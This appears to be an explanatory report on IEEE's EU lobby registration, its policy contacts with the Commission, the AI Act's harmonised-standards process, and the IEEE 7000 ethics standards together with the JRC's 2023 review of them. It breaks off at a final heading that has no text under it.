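# IEEE's EU Transparency Register entry and its engagement on AI Act standards

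## What IEEE is, and how EU lobby registration and AI standards work

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association for engineers that also publishes technical standards. It is a charity under US law. It was formed in 1963, when the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, founded in 1884, merged with the Institute of Radio Engineers. IEEE Europe, the association's Vienna office, reports over 533,000 members in more than 190 countries. Membership first passed 500,000 in 2025, according to IEEE (2025).

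IEEE's revenue comes mostly from its own activities, which US charities report as program services. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Institute Of Electrical And Electronics Engineers Inc* show revenue of $650.2 million and expenses of $534.9 million in 2023. Program services brought in 87.9% of that revenue, and contributions 0.5%. Revenue rose to $714.1 million in 2024, according to Impala's *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Inc*.

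The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) develops IEEE's standards, including the 7000 series on ethical aspects of autonomous and intelligent systems. Companies and other organisations can join IEEE SA as entity members, although IEEE's members are mainly individual engineers. IEEE therefore has technical expertise to offer in discussions of AI standards, and it also wants people to use its own standards. EU rules on lobbying and standardisation determine, respectively, what IEEE has to disclose about its contacts with the EU institutions and the legal weight of its standards.

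### The Transparency Register

The Transparency Register is the EU's public database of "interest representatives", its term for organisations and people that try to influence EU law and policy. It is meant to let the public see which interests are being promoted to the EU institutions, on whose behalf and with what resources. The European Parliament, the Council and the European Commission run it under a joint agreement that entered into force on 1 July 2021.

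Registration is formally voluntary, but under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* the institutions can require it for particular activities. They have done so for the activities that matter most to lobbyists. Commissioners meet only registered interest representatives. Parliament requires registration for long-term access passes, speaking at committee hearings and taking part in its intergroups, which are informal groups of members.

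The register covers meetings and events with the EU institutions, contributions to consultations, campaigns, position papers and commissioned research when they aim to influence EU policy or decisions. Legal form, size and location make no difference, so a US association falls under the same rules as a trade body in Brussels. An organisation with branches in several countries registers once for all of them.

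Lawyers who help a client comply with existing law do not have to register for that work, and neither do people who follow EU policy only for research or journalism. The most important exemption for a technical association covers replies to direct and specific requests from an EU institution for facts, data or expert input, which do not count as lobbying. For example, an engineering body can answer a Commission official's question about how to test a system for bias without this counting as lobbying, but a position paper it sends on its own initiative to shape a law on bias testing would count.

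The registration form has 15 headings. The parts most useful to an outside reader are:

- the organisation's goals and remit, in at most 1,000 characters;
- the EU laws and policies that it targets, by title and not just by policy area;
- its related publications, events and campaigns;
- the number of people who do the lobbying, also expressed in full-time equivalents;
- its memberships, members and affiliated bodies;
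- its financial data, including any EU grants towards its operating costs.

The staff figure includes unpaid people, such as volunteers and academics, who lobby for the organisation. This matters for a body that relies on its members' spare time. Hours are converted to full-time equivalents, so three people who spend 40, 20 and 10 hours a week on lobbying make 70 hours, or 1.75 full-time posts at 40 hours each.

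The Commission's systems, rather than the registrant, supply some of the information. They add the organisation's meetings with senior Commission figures and its seats in Commission expert groups, which advise the Commission on policy. They also add its contributions to public consultations since July 2018, but only where the organisation gave its registration number and agreed to publication.

#### What each category has to disclose about money

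The financial figures depend on whose interests the registrant says it represents. All of them refer to the last financial year with closed accounts.

- An organisation that promotes its own interests, or those of its members, gives an estimate of its annual lobbying costs as a range. The estimate takes in staff, office costs, campaigns, travel, consultants and a share of membership fees. The organisation also names each intermediary that it hired, with a cost bracket for each. An intermediary is a consultancy or law firm that lobbies for a client.
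- An intermediary names every client for which it lobbied and gives a revenue bracket for each. The register adds these up to produce the intermediary's total lobbying revenue. Generic entries such as "other small clients" are not acceptable.
- An organisation that does not represent commercial interests gives its total budget and its main sources of funding. It names a contributor only if the contribution is above €10,000 and also exceeds 10% of the budget.

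A non-commercial registrant therefore gives no figure for lobbying costs. Its budget covers everything it does, so a registrant with a large budget may do very little lobbying. Under the *Guidelines*, only registrants in the first category must name the intermediaries they hire, so a consultancy's work for a non-commercial body may be visible only in the consultancy's own entry.

The category depends on what an organisation and its members mainly do, so even a non-profit association of companies counts as commercial. If IEEE had registered as non-commercial with its 2023 revenue as the budget, the 10% threshold for naming donors would have been about $65 million. All the contributions in its US tax filing for that year came to $3.5 million, so it would have had no donor to name.

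#### Who checks an entry

Registrants supply the information and are responsible for its accuracy. The register's Secretariat screens every new application for eligibility and data quality before publication and can question an entry at any later time. Registrants must renew their entry every 12 months. If they miss the deadline, the system suspends the entry, then removes it two weeks later if they still have not updated it. Earlier declarations stay available on the EU's open data portal.

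Anyone can complain that a registrant has broken the code of conduct. If the Secretariat agrees, it can remove the entry and, in serious cases, bar the organisation from registering again for 20 working days to two years.

The European Court of Auditors has found these checks inadequate. The Brussels Times' *Auditors slam EU’s untransparent transparency register* lists better data quality checks among the court's recommendations. A cost range or staff number in the register is best read as the organisation's own estimate, which the Secretariat may not have questioned.

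### Which meetings the Commission publishes

Until the end of 2024, only commissioners, their cabinets (private offices) and directors-general, who head the Commission's departments, had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. That was about 400 people, according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency* (2024). Directors and heads of unit did not have to publish theirs.

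Two European Commission decisions changed this from 1 January 2025. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extended the duty to all managers down to head of unit, bringing the total to about 1,500 officials. It also barred these managers from meeting interest representatives who should be in the register but are not. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) sets matching publication rules for commissioners and their cabinets. Within two weeks of a meeting, the Commission must now publish the date, place, subject and participating organisations, along with minutes that set out the main points, the positions and any conclusions. It does not publish the names of individual lobbyists.

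The wider duty made many more meetings public. In *New data, more corporate access* (2025), Kergueno, who writes for the campaign group Transparency International EU, counted 5,813 meetings in roughly the first four months of the new Commission, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous Commission. The count is per organisation, so a meeting with three lobby groups is counted three times. Of the total, 492 concerned digital policy, a field that includes the AI Act. The Good Lobby's *Meeting minutes charade* (2025) complained that the minutes often reveal almost nothing.

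An empty meeting list is much stronger evidence from 2025 onwards than for earlier years. Before 2025, it means only that no commissioner, cabinet member or director-general published a meeting with the organisation, which could still have met directors and heads of unit any number of times. From 2025, it should rule out scheduled policy meetings with any Commission manager.

The rules still leave out many contacts with lobbyists. Officials below head of unit do not have to publish their meetings, and the two decisions do not stop them from meeting unregistered lobbyists. Daniel Freund, a member of the European Parliament, responded to the new rules by calling for the ban on such meetings to cover all Commission staff who deal with political matters. The decisions also exempt spontaneous meetings and meetings in which an organisation answers a specific Commission request for expertise. Conference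 appearances, letters and consultation responses do not count as meetings. The rules also do not cover contacts with CEN and CENELEC, the bodies that write the AI Act's standards, because these are independent of the EU institutions.

Managers' meetings are published on the website of the department concerned, but the *Guidelines*, which predate the change, describe the list in a register entry as covering only the older, smaller group. A search for an organisation's meetings should therefore include the departments' pages. A listed meeting is evidence of access, but it does not establish that the organisation changed anyone's mind.

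### How a standard gets legal weight under the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to sort job applications. The Act sets out what providers of these systems must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards.

EU law recognises CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI as the three European standardisation organisations. A harmonised standard is a European standard that one or more of them write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. IEEE is not one of the three, though engineers widely use its standards.

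Risk management shows how the system works. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) traces the path from the legal text to an officially recognised standard. Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must reduce risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Article 8 adds that this judgement must take account of the state of the art. Neither article specifies to whom the risk must be acceptable, who should judge this or how.

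The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, which identifies the legal requirements to cover and sets a delivery date. It consults the standardisation organisations on a draft and needs approval from representatives of EU governments. The organisations may refuse the request, though they rarely do. CEN and CENELEC accepted the AI Act request in 2023. According to the Commission, the request covers ten areas: risk management, data quality and governance, logging, transparency to users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

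JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards body. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and they may not disclose working drafts. On Article 9, the experts could specify which kinds of expert should judge the remaining risk, when the provider should consult the people affected, and which known hazards belong on a checklist. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the experts can set numerical limits like those for lead in food, because AI systems are too varied and the field has no comparable record of long use.

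The drafters are supposed to build on international standards where these fit, but some do not. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has different aims and definitions from the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

A finished draft goes to the national standards bodies, first for comments and a preliminary vote (the "enquiry") and then for a formal vote. If their comments conflict, the drafters have to find a compromise or reject some of them. The drafters may also drop a disputed passage, which can leave the standard covering less than the Commission asked for. If the formal vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC publish the text.

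After the standard is published, the Commission still has to assess whether it meets the request and fits the Act. Commission representatives attend JTC 21 meetings during drafting, partly to catch problems before this assessment, but they do not write any of the text. If the assessment is positive, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard its special legal effect. An annex shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.

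Citation creates the presumption of conformity. If a provider follows the cited risk management standard, its system is presumed to meet the parts of Article 9 that the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The presumption does not extend to requirements outside the standard, such as human oversight, which is a separate area of the request.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may work directly from the legal text, or use a guide, an industry code or a standard from another organisation, including IEEE. Such documents may be available sooner or suit a particular product better, and following one may well produce a compliant system, but it does not create a presumption of conformity. The provider has to show, requirement by requirement, that what it did satisfies the Act.

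## IEEE's European policy office, register entry and Commission meetings, from 2011

IEEE runs its European policy work from Vienna through a volunteer committee, with help from NOVE, a public affairs consultancy in Brussels. The work covers energy as well as digital technology, and AI is one of many subjects. Most of the available information about this work comes from IEEE itself.

### How the policy operation developed

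IEEE's Region 8 covers members in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In 2011 it made cooperation with European institutions and agencies one of its main priorities, according to a summary published alongside *Stay Updated on IEEE’s Public Policy Efforts in Europe* by Massimo Pellegrino, who manages IEEE's European policy programme. *Digital Platforms and Societal Harm*, a presentation Pellegrino gave on 14 October 2024, dates IEEE's first ad hoc policy initiative in Europe to 2011. However, *Initiative That Advises EU Policymakers on Energy and ICT Makes Headway*, a 2016 article from IEEE's news service, The Institute, describes the initiative as active only "since 2013".

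In 2014 IEEE set up two volunteer working groups, one on energy and one on information and communications technology (ICT). The initiative also began holding summits, with one on internet governance in December 2014 and one on green energy in November 2015. Marko Delimar, who led it, told The Institute that EU officials had come to see IEEE as a resource and had welcomed more contact. By October 2024 IEEE had held five summits in cooperation with Commission departments, according to Pellegrino.

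IEEE (2017) announced the opening of its Vienna office on 26 September 2017. The office was called the European Technology Centre and was set up to serve industry, universities and governments. Its two named contacts were Clara Neppel, senior director for European business operations, and Hermann Brand, director for European standards affairs, so the office dealt with standards as well as policy from the start. It is now called IEEE Europe and describes standardisation as a key focus.

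In 2018 IEEE created the European Public Policy Committee (EPPC) to coordinate its policy work in Europe. As of October 2024, Pellegrino describes the following structure:

- The EPPC has 13 voting members and is chaired by Magdalena Salazar Palma.
- Each of the two working groups has 12 IEEE members, plus two or three liaisons. Costas Vournas chairs the energy group and Giambattista Gruosso the ICT group.
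- The working groups hold monthly calls, draft policy papers, answer EU consultations and meet officials. IEEE renewed their membership every two years from 2017 to 2023, with another round due in 2025.
- The Vienna office supports the working groups, and NOVE in turn supports the Vienna office.

The EPPC says it aims to provide "independent and unbiased" advice, but also to "advocate public policies" and "shape policy options". The Transparency Register covers the advocacy and policy-shaping work.

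A June 2026 version of IEEE Europe's *Public Policy* still describes the EPPC and the same two working groups, with volunteers from the EU and European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries.

### Who may state an IEEE position

IEEE has many committees and hundreds of thousands of members, so a document with its name on it may represent all of IEEE or only part of it. Under the rules in IEEE's *About The Global Policy Caucus*, the Board of Directors approves position statements on behalf of the global membership. Other parts of IEEE may issue statements within their own geographic, technical or mission scope, as long as they do not contradict an approved IEEE position. The Global Policy Caucus, a group of volunteers, oversees the process and advises the Board. Pellegrino is one of two staff members listed with the caucus for 2026.

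A separate rule, IEEE Policy 15, sorts policy documents by type. Pellegrino summarises three:

- **Position statements** set out the definitive position of IEEE, or of one of its units, and make specific recommendations to policymakers.
- **Technology policy white papers** explain the pros and cons of policy options without recommending any of them.
- **Other policy communications** are letters, testimony, speeches, press releases and consultation responses that discuss or describe IEEE's position.

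An EPPC position statement on AI would therefore be an official statement from IEEE's European policy committee, but it would have the authority of IEEE as a whole only if the Board had approved it. A white paper describing the advantages of IEEE's standards would not be a recommendation that the EU adopt them. A personal opinion that an IEEE member gives at a conference does not set IEEE policy.

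In October 2024 the EPPC had seven approved policy documents, on subjects such as smart ports, green hydrogen and cybersecurity. Six more were still under development, including one on AI. The AI Act had already become law, so the AI document could no longer influence its original text, but it could still affect how the EU applied the Act. IEEE also commented through consultation responses, and Pellegrino lists AI among their subjects.

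### IEEE's entry in the Transparency Register

IEEE has referred readers to its entry in the Transparency Register for a description of its fields of interest, but it gives no registration number and repeats none of the entry's figures. The entry's contents are unconfirmed and would need to be checked in the register.

Other sources give partial information on some of the fields. One of the most useful is *NOVE*, a page on LobbyFacts, a website that republishes register data. It copies the consultancy's own register entry as it stood on 25 April 2024. Another is IEEE's *Cybersecurity for a stronger and more resilient digital Europe* (2020), a set of EPPC recommendations on the website of the European Internet Forum, where members can publish their policy papers. IEEE Europe gives the address of the Vienna office.

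| Field in IEEE's entry | What other sources show | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Registration number and date | Unconfirmed | – |
| Category | Unconfirmed | – |
| Addresses | IEEE Technology Centre GmbH, Heinestrasse 38, 1020 Vienna; no Brussels office listed (IEEE Europe) | Undated |
| Goals and remit | Wording unconfirmed; the EPPC's own purposes are public (Pellegrino) | October 2024 |
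| EU files targeted | IEEE's list unconfirmed; NOVE declared 12 items for IEEE (LobbyFacts) | 2023 |
| People who lobby | Number and full-time equivalent unconfirmed | – |
| Lobbying costs or budget | Unconfirmed; NOVE declared up to €10,000 from IEEE (LobbyFacts) | 2023 |
| Intermediaries | NOVE, by its own declaration (LobbyFacts) | 2023 and 2024 |
| Memberships | Probably the European Internet Forum (IEEE) | December 2020 |
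| Expert groups | IEEE's seats unconfirmed; Pellegrino lists groups in which IEEE members took part (Pellegrino) | October 2024 |

The most important missing detail is the category IEEE registered under, because it determines whether IEEE has to estimate its lobbying costs and name NOVE. If IEEE registered as non-commercial, it has to do neither, and NOVE's declaration might be the only public figure for any of IEEE's EU lobbying spending.

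Readers would also need to interpret the number of lobbyists carefully, because it includes volunteers. The committee and the two working groups have up to 37 members in total, excluding liaisons, but a volunteer who joins one call a month adds very little to the full-time equivalent.

### What NOVE declared about its work for IEEE

NOVE declared IEEE as a client for 2023 in the lowest revenue band, up to €10,000. IEEE therefore accounted for less than half a percent of NOVE's total lobbying revenue that year, which was €2,205,000. NOVE's largest client, the chip equipment maker Applied Materials, was in the €200,000 to €299,999 band.

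The files NOVE listed for IEEE match the subjects of the two working groups. Seven of the 12 items concern energy, climate and related industrial policy, including electricity market design, the gas package and the energy performance of buildings. The other five are digital: the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Health Data Space, the Gigabit Infrastructure Act and the Gigabit Recommendation. NOVE did not break down the €10,000 between them, but even the whole sum would not have bought much of a consultancy's time on the AI Act.

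The declaration covers only NOVE's lobbying revenue, not IEEE's own staff, its volunteers' time or any other services NOVE provided. It is therefore a poor guide to the total size of IEEE's policy work, but it suggests that IEEE was not paying NOVE for a large lobbying campaign.

CEN-CENELEC, which writes the AI Act's harmonised standards, was also a NOVE client in 2023, in the same band as IEEE. For CEN-CENELEC, NOVE listed only the EU's standardisation strategy, not the AI Act. Nothing in the declarations indicates that NOVE worked on AI standards for either client.

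NOVE named IEEE again in its client list for 2024, the financial year then under way, but gave no amount. CEN-CENELEC was not on that list. Pellegrino's presentation confirms that NOVE was still supporting the Vienna office in October 2024. It is unconfirmed whether the arrangement continued after that, and what IEEE paid from 2024 onwards.

#### NOVE's own meetings on AI

NOVE had 23 published meetings with commissioners' cabinets between January 2015 and November 2023. Two of them concerned AI, and both were with Werner Stengg, a member of the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy. The subject was "Artificial Intelligence" on 24 November 2020 and the AI Act on 8 June 2023.

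There is no evidence that NOVE held either meeting for IEEE. In 2023 it declared work on the AI Act for ten other clients, including Google, Adobe, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the engineering company ABB. Most of them paid NOVE far more than IEEE did. The 2023 meeting took place while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, so any of these clients could have had reason to ask for it.

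### Contacts with the Commission

No meeting between IEEE and the Commission has been confirmed from the Commission's published lists, though the lists may include some. Integrity Watch EU's searchable database, *Commission Meetings*, covers meetings since November 2014, and Kergueno reports that an update in April 2025 added those held by managers. A search may need IEEE's full name as well as the abbreviation, because NOVE's declarations use the full name.

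Accounts from IEEE and from people or organisations involved do describe several contacts:

- **December 2014, internet governance.** Megan Richards, principal adviser in DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, spoke on a panel at IEEE's Brussels summit. EuroISPA (2015), an association of internet service providers whose president was on the same panel, confirms this independently of IEEE.
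- **July, probably 2019 or 2020, several digital and climate subjects.** A delegation of European IEEE members had a "high-level meeting" with DG CONNECT, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Inside IEEE’s European Public Policy Efforts*. They discussed possible cooperation on AI, blockchain, cybersecurity, sustainability and decarbonisation. The article names no officials.
- **Probably early 2021, cybersecurity.** EPPC representatives presented recommendations to Commission officials, whom IEEE does not name. The account is undated but refers to the EU's "recently adopted" cybersecurity strategy, which dates from December 2020.
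- **30 June, probably 2021, the Commission's AI proposal.** Salvatore Scalzo, a policy and legal officer at the Commission, was a speaker at an EPPC webinar announced in IEEE Region 8's *IEEE European Public Policy Webinar on Artificial Intelligence*. The programme included IEEE's work on AI standards and certification.
- **Undated, energy and transport.** Policy officers and team leaders from the Commission's energy and transport departments attended a meeting of the EPPC's energy working group in Brussels, as reported by Jovanović, in *Meeting of the Working Group on*, a notice from the University of Zagreb.

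The date of the DG CONNECT meeting is inferred from an IEEE Spectrum article. The article refers to July as past and to a webinar on 23 September as upcoming, so IEEE Spectrum probably published it in August. It also describes the EPPC's work in the previous year, so it can't date from before 2019. It describes IEEE's part in the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which finished its work in 2020, as "recent".

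Under the rules at the time, the Commission had to disclose the DG CONNECT meeting only if the director-general or a cabinet member took part. It is unclear from IEEE Spectrum's phrase "high-level" whether either did.

The webinar and the energy meeting would not normally appear in the Commission's lists, even under the rules in force since 2025. Much of IEEE's contact with the Commission may be of this kind, so the lists may show only a small part of it.

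Pellegrino gives a much larger figure, reporting in-person meetings with about 50 "EU officials, MEPs, and representatives of associations". The presentation does not state the period, the subjects of the meetings or how many of the 50 worked for the Commission. The figure is IEEE's own count of its network and cannot be read as 50 Commission meetings or 50 meetings about AI.

IEEE Europe continued to hold public events in 2026. Recent items in its *News* include a discussion on digital infrastructure in Vienna in May and a seminar on human rights and ICT standards, but no meeting with the Commission.

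### Seats in expert groups

Expert groups gave IEEE members a more regular route to EU officials than single meetings. Pellegrino lists six groups or sets of groups in which IEEE members have taken part:

- the High-Level Expert Group on AI;
- the Stakeholder Cybersecurity Certification Group;
- the advisory group of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency;
- expert groups on smart buildings;
- an expert group on climate change policy;
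- an expert group on smart energy.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI is the most relevant to the AI Act. The Commission set it up in 2018 and drew on its ethics guidelines for AI when preparing the Act. IEEE Spectrum also refers to "IEEE involvement" in the group.

Neither source names the people concerned or explains how the Commission appointed them. The Commission appoints some experts in a personal capacity and others to represent an organisation, and an IEEE member appointed in a personal capacity does not give IEEE a seat. Pellegrino uses both descriptions, writing in one place that IEEE members "have been part of" the groups and in another of the "representation of IEEE" in them. The Commission's membership lists would show which description is correct for each group.

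The European Multi-Stakeholder Platform on ICT Standardisation advises the Commission on standards policy. IEEE's 2017 announcement lists participation in the platform as an activity of the Vienna office itself, not just of individual members. The platform let IEEE discuss ICT standards with the Commission before the AI Act existed, but it does not draft harmonised standards.

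## The IEEE 7000 ethics standards and the Commission's review of them, from 2016

IEEE started working on AI ethics five years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In April 2016 it launched a global initiative on the ethics of "autonomous and intelligent systems", a term that covers both robots and AI software. The initiative led to *Ethically Aligned Design*, a series of reports on how to take human values into account when designing technology. More than 700 experts contributed, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

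The first standards projects began in 2016. On 20 September, IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE-CS Sponsors IEEE and IEEE-SA's New Project Defining Model Processes* (2016) announced P7000, a project on ethics in system design. In December, IEEE SA authorised a project on transparency.

IEEE SA also wrote criteria for certifying AI systems, under a programme called ECPAIS. These became the basis of CertifAIEd, which trains assessors and certifies products for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Most of the standards give developers a process to follow, while the certification criteria list the evidence an assessor should look for.

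### What the main standards require

**IEEE 7000, ethics in system design.** AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021) gives the standard's publication date as 15 September 2021. The international bodies ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022. According to StandICT.eu's *IEEE P7000*, the developer asks stakeholders which values matter to them, ranks those values and traces each one through to the design. For example, the developer of a system that ranks job applications might learn that applicants worry about career breaks. It could then write a requirement that a break must not lower an applicant's rank, and record how the software meets it. iTeh Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022) notes that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy.

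IEEE SA published IEEE 7001, its standard on transparency, on 4 March 2022. The developer chooses a level of transparency for each of several audiences and has to show that the system reaches it.

Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* describes the seven-year project that ended with the publication of IEEE 7003, the standard on algorithmic bias, in January 2025. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (2025), the standard covers how to choose data for checking bias, how to set and communicate the limits within which an algorithm is valid, and how to stop users from misreading its results. The developer records this work in a "bias profile". The standard does not treat all bias as harmful. For instance, a system that ranks job applications has to favour relevant experience but should not favour one sex.

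All three are active standards, and the series is still growing. IEEE SA's *PARs Under Development* lists a 2024 standard on systems that imitate empathy, a 2025 standard on machine-readable privacy terms, and a draft, P7022, on generative and agentic AI in businesses.

### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

IEEE 7001 has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, give shortened versions of two of these scales as they apply to robots. They helped write the standard and were describing a 2021 draft, so the final wording may differ.

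| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action on request | The same log in an existing open or industry format, plus high-level decisions |
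| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if" questions | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets the requirements of levels 1 to 3. A developer can provide users with the level 2 simulation without the level 1 manual, because the levels for users are not cumulative.

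The same approach applies to software. A system that ranks job applications for a recruiter would have to provide the following:

- **At level 1 for users,** a manual that explains how the system treats different kinds of application, such as one with a career break or a foreign degree.
- **At level 3 for users,** a function that lets the recruiter select an applicant and ask why the system ranked that person tenth.

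Most developers could write the manual without changing the system. The explanation is much harder, and Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021. A language model can now answer the recruiter's question fluently, but even a plausible answer would fail if it did not reflect how the system produced the ranking, because the draft defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of a decision.

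The standard does not prescribe a level for each type of product. Winfield and colleagues recommend basing the choice on an assessment of the ethical risks. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, the manufacturer chooses levels 1 and 2 for users, because the robot has only a few simple behaviours, but level 3 for accident investigators.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. A buyer therefore learns almost nothing from a bare claim that a product "complies with IEEE 7001", which Winfield and colleagues call misleading. The buyer needs to see the level for each audience.

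#### Comparison with Article 13 of the AI Act

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, in this case the employer. The provider must also supply instructions for use. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers* quotes the requirement that these be "concise, complete, correct" and clear.

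The level 1 manual is the closest match to these instructions, but it would not be enough on its own. Article 13 lists what the instructions must contain, including the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight arrangements, and a manual about the system's behaviour could omit some of these. The level 3 function could help a recruiter interpret the rankings, but Article 13 does not require that function, and a provider might achieve the same result with good documentation and a clear display.

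Article 13 also has no scale, so a level under IEEE 7001 cannot be converted into a degree of legal compliance. It concerns deployers, whereas IEEE 7001 also covers groups such as investigators and the public. The logs that IEEE 7001 requires for investigators correspond more closely to Article 12, on record-keeping.

Providers still have time to prepare. The *Article 13* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

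### The Joint Research Centre's study

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, published a detailed study of IEEE's AI standards in January 2023. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, examined eight documents:

- three standards from the 7000 series in final or draft form, on ethics in system design, transparency and algorithmic bias;
- IEEE 7010, a recommended practice on assessing how AI affects human well-being;
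- P2841, a draft on evaluating deep learning systems;
- three sets of ECPAIS certification criteria, on accountability, transparency and bias.

IEEE SA supplied the documents, several of which were not public. The study thanks IEEE SA for "many useful and productive discussions" with the Commission on AI standards. This is firmer evidence of contact than IEEE's own accounts because it comes from the Commission's side, but the study does not give their dates or participants. The study also thanks Salvatore Scalzo, the Commission official who spoke at IEEE's webinar on the AI proposal.

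#### How the JRC compared the documents with the draft Act

Two JRC experts reviewed each document separately, using the same questionnaire, and then met to agree on an assessment. They scored how well the document covered each relevant requirement the draft Act set for high-risk systems. The score combined breadth and depth, and a score of 1 meant full coverage at the right level of detail. Other experts then compared the most relevant IEEE standards with related work by ISO and IEC.

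| Document | Risk management | Data | Transparency | Record-keeping | Human oversight | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Quality management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.33 | – | – | – | – |
| P7001 | – | – | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.38 | – | – |
| P7003 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.25 | – | 0.19 | 0.12 | – |
| IEEE 7010 | 0.38 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.12 |
| P2841 | 0.20 | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.17 |
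| Accountability criteria | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Transparency criteria | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Bias criteria | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 0.38 |

A dash means the experts gave no score, usually because the document contained little relevant to that requirement. No document fully covered any requirement. The transparency standard scored only 0.22 on transparency, because it covers explanations of a system's behaviour better than the specific items the Act requires in the instructions for use.

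The scores are rough expert judgements, and Soler Garrido and colleagues advise readers not to rely on them alone. For example, the scores understate the value of P7003 because bias matters to almost every requirement but had no article of its own in the draft Act.

#### What the JRC found and recommended

The study identified three standards as very relevant:

- **P7003, on bias.** The draft covered the subject thoroughly, while the comparable ISO/IEC specification was little more than an outline. It needed more guidance on choosing measures of bias and deciding how much bias is too much.
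- **P7001, on transparency.** Its main strength was record-keeping, especially its guidance on logging an AI system's decisions and internal events, which the experts had not found in other standards. Some of its terms, such as "detailed" and "appropriate", were too vague to test consistently. It also had little on how people can intervene in a system's operation. The experts thought that its highest levels went beyond the Act and relied on explanation methods that were not yet mature.
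- **IEEE 7000, on ethics in system design.** It dealt with the risks of a particular product, whereas the ISO/IEC guidance on AI risk mainly concerned risks to the organisation. However, it covered only the early stages of development, while the Act requires risk management throughout a system's life. It was also neutral about which values a developer should put first, and the Act is specifically about health, safety and fundamental rights.

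The experts rated the certification criteria less favourably. About half of the accountability criteria were repetitive, too abstract or not directly applicable to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the transparency criteria were partly out of date. Scoring also depended heavily on the individual assessor. The experts still thought that a selection of the criteria could help check compliance once aligned with the future European standards.

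The study encouraged the European standardisation organisations, which were about to plan their work on the AI Act, to use IEEE's work as well as that of ISO and IEC. It suggested that material from P7003 and the record-keeping parts of P7001 could go into a standard on trustworthiness that JTC 21 was planning. IEEE 7000 would need to be adapted to European values and combined with more technical guidance on AI risks. The study did not propose that the EU recognise IEEE's standards directly.

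A JRC report does not bind the Commission, and this one has a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The report gave the IEEE standards neither legal status nor a presumption of conformity.

#### Changes since the review

The experts worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which Parliament and the Council went on to amend. Several changes affect the comparison:

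- **Terminology.** Article 13 of the proposal referred to "users", while the European Commission's *Article 13*, which shows the text as of July 2026, refers to "deployers". The "users" in IEEE 7001 are the people who operate a system, so they may be employees of the deployer.
- **Explanations.** The final Article 13 requires the instructions to cover, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* identifies explainability techniques as a way to supply this information. The higher levels of IEEE 7001 may therefore be more useful than the JRC thought, although they are still not compulsory.
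- **Bias.** The proposal required providers to examine their data for possible biases. The final Act also requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them, which makes the subject of IEEE 7003 more important.

IEEE's documents have changed too. The JRC reviewed P7003 three years before the standard was published, when some sections were still undeveloped. It reviewed an October 2021 draft of IEEE 7001, although the final version was available when the study came out. The scores therefore do not assess the current standards against the current Act.

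### How IEEE has promoted the series in Europe

IEEE SA offers free PDFs of IEEE 7003 and, according to its *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), IEEE 7001. Free access makes it easier for small companies and public bodies to try the standards.

IEEE also promotes the series on its European website and at events, including the webinar on the Commission's AI proposal. IEEE Europe's page *AI, Data and Governance* presents the 7000 series and CertifAIEd as products of *Ethically Aligned Design* and links IEEE's work to frameworks such as the AI Act. The page also features a series of four webinars organised with a project of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, but these dealt with AI and sustainability rather than the standards.

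#### The Joint Specification and its planned label

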